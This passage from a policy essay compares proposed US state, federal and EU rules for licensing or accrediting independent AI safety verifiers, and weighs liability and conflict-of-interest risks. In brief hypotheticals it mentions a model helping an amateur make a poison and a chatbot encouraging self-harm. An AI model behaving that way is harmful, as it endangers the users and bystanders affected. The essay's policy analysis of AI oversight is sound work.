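This is the better rule while the tests are immature. A strong presumption would give developers a reason to volunteer, but it would also make victims bear the losses from the verifier's mistakes. Without one, SB 813 offers developers little beyond reputation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws are a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". Unless those requirements come, few auditors may apply in California.

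### The federal bill and the other states

Congress is considering true licensing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced its safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to BillTrack50, the bill's main rule would have licensed IVOs continually assess whether the safety frameworks of "very large" developers adequately reduce catastrophic risks. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk puts the threshold for very large firms at $5 billion in revenue. It also reports that the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and would have the Government Accountability Office monitor whether there are enough verifiers.

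Unlike the Illinois auditor, a licensed IVO would judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, so a company could fail despite having kept every promise. In the June draft, a federal centre would define acceptable risk with help from the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Verifiers would report to the centre at least twice a year.

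The bill would also override state laws that impose new audit-related duties on developers, so Illinois's requirement might never take effect. As of September 17, 2026, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December.

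| Measure | Who may do the checking | Must developers use them? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Any competent auditor without a financial interest | Yes, if they are large | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors, for audits of compliance with state law | No | Signed in September 2026; applies from 2029 |
| California SB 813 | IVOs that the state has designated | No | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by 2028 |
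| FRONTIER Act | IVOs with a federal licence | Yes, if they are very large | In a House committee in mid-September 2026 |

Other states are at earlier stages. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due by November 1, 2026, of whether IVOs and a licence for them would be feasible. The Ohio Legislature's bill *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* would create such a licence. A bill on the New York State Senate website would let a state office accredit verifiers, revoke their accreditation and stop their staff from joining developers for a period afterwards.

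### The companies' own proposals

A company that signed September's voluntary White House accord could probably keep its promise to work with outside evaluators by hiring an inexperienced firm for a week.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stricter oversight in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios report in December.

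Sacks's objection holds better for rules in general than for these audit laws. A large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor, but Illinois exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its audits, and the federal bill's continuing assessments would start at a far higher threshold. Capture of the verifiers is a more realistic worry.

### What European law asks for

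Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk," to evaluate the models, including by attacking them to find flaws, and to document the work. A developer's own staff can do all of it. An explanatory passage in the Act mentions independent external testing as an option, but such passages create no duties.

The Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Those experts would work for the regulator, which avoids the problem of a developer choosing its own examiner.

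Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk. They need not do so if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable, in which case they must allow for the extra uncertainty. Evaluators need relevant expertise, experience of testing models and adequate security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets where necessary. No public body accredits them. The developer judges whether they qualify, although the EU's AI Office can question that judgement when it supervises the developer.

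Signing is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, but it doesn't have to use outside testing to do so.

Europe uses official assessors for some other systems. The Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, and providers must show that these systems meet the rules before selling them. Some systems, including many medical devices and some facial recognition systems, need a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national authority has approved and can suspend. Most other providers assess their own systems. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but a later regulation changed the timetable for several high-risk duties.

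### How New York City's audits went wrong

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours candidates from each racial group and of each sex. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

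To test compliance, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The study could not show that the roughly 95% of employers that appeared not to comply had broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that says its recruiters make the real decisions need not publish anything, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

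The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, a threshold US officials often use as a rough test for discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

Enforcement did little to resolve the doubt. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

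Licensing auditors would not have fixed these problems, because most employers never hired one. Illinois has avoided the worst of them by using computing and revenue thresholds, which leave a large developer little room to argue that it is exempt. But Illinois officials will also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

### Who is liable for a wrong assurance

Suppose a verifier concludes that a model can't help an amateur make a poison, and three months later an amateur uses the model to make one. The developer might sue the verifier for breach of contract but would probably recover little. Audit contracts often limit damages, and a developer that withheld information would share the blame.

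Investors or business customers who relied on the report would have a harder time winning a claim. US courts have long worried about making auditors liable to everyone who reads their work. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court mostly limited claims for an auditor's negligence to the client, but allowed a narrower claim by people the auditor meant to influence. An auditor who knowingly signs a false report risks fraud claims from many more people.

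Someone who suffers a physical injury may have a better case. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. A verifier that lets a developer advertise its approval could face a similar argument.

The closest warning comes from medical devices, where the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly filling them with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it, but a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021. An AI verifier working at AAL-1 or AAL-2 could be similarly deceived, so its report should state which claims it took on trust.

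The June draft in Congress would have given IVOs a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Some protection is reasonable, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any existing evaluator, and insurers may refuse to cover the risk. But complete protection would remove a good reason for evaluators to be careful. A fairer law would cap damages for honest mistakes, leave reckless or dishonest verifiers fully liable, and require insurance up to the cap. The EU already requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless a government assumes the risk.

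### Whether licensing would help

An evaluator that gives a false answer on its AEF-1 checklist risks only its reputation. If evaluators needed a licence, a regulator could revoke it and stop them from working. Licensing can also require checks that no client thought to ask for. Four developers did not notice Irregular's open internet connection, which an inspector might have found by testing the network before granting a licence.

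Fathom (2026) argues that competition will keep licensed verifiers good at their work. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in which the government revokes the licences of those whose work fails in practice. This would let methods improve faster than a legislature could rewrite them.

AI verifiers could fail as credit rating agencies did before 2008. Several officially recognised agencies competed to rate mortgage investments, and the banks selling the investments chose and paid them, so competition rewarded the agencies for pleasing the banks. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. AI verifiers would have the same incentive if developers could choose among them, and revoking a licence after a catastrophe would be too late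 to prevent the harm.

There is good evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and other people check their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so repeat checks might work less well for AI. But a regulator could still choose the evaluator and collect the fee from the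 AI developer.

The shortage of evaluators makes this harder. Only a few dozen exist, and many would be unsuitable for a given developer because they lack the relevant expertise or have conflicts of interest. If a regulator licensed ten and four had ties to the company under review, it could assign the work to only six. Strict entry requirements would reduce the number of evaluators just as new laws increased demand for them. Large accounting firms could fill the gap quickly, but Brown's account of the European audits suggests that they are better at checking paperwork than algorithms.

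Cost would have the same effect. California's administration estimated that an earlier version of its auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. There may be many more auditors, since the registry also covers ordinary business software, but even a tenth of that fee would be a noticeable expense for a university group or a three-person nonprofit.

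The most serious objection to accreditation is that officials could use it to exclude critics. The bill on the New York State Senate website would let the accrediting office impose whatever requirements it considers reasonably necessary to protect the quality and independence of verification. An honest official could use that power well, but a hostile one could decide that an organisation campaigning for stricter AI laws is too biased to verify anything. An official close to the safety movement could exclude its opponents on the same ground.

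### Limiting licences to where they matter

Governments can avoid much of this damage by licensing only two activities. The first is official assurance, which means writing reports that the law requires or that give a developer a legal benefit. Other people rely on these reports without being able to check them, so verifiers should have to prove that they are competent and independent. A regulator should assign the verifier, as in the Gujarat experiment, and receive the full report.

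The second is testing that could seriously hurt bystanders, such as giving hacking tools to an agent whose safeguards are off. Here the licence should depend on containment and security, not on whether the evaluator's opinions are balanced. A small group that cannot afford its own secure facility could run its tests at a licensed organisation's facility.

Everything else should stay open to anyone. A student who finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm should be able to say so without registering, since others can check the finding by trying to reproduce it. Official verifiers should have to consider such published findings and explain why they reject any that contradict their own. That would give unlicensed critics some influence over assurance without making them pay for a licence or ask an official's permission.

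Licensed verifiers should also be free to hire unlicensed specialists, as long as the verifiers take responsibility for the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and joint teams for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has. SecureBio could then provide the biology expertise for a broader audit without proving that it can also inspect a company's finances or networks.

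Even for official assurance, governments should probably rely on accreditation for the first few years before making licences compulsory. They could start by requiring accredited evaluators for the AI systems they buy, which would take fewer evaluators than a national mandate. They would learn how many applicants fail and whether two accredited teams reach the same conclusion about the same model. If the teams often disagree, licensing would give the public too much confidence in the tests.
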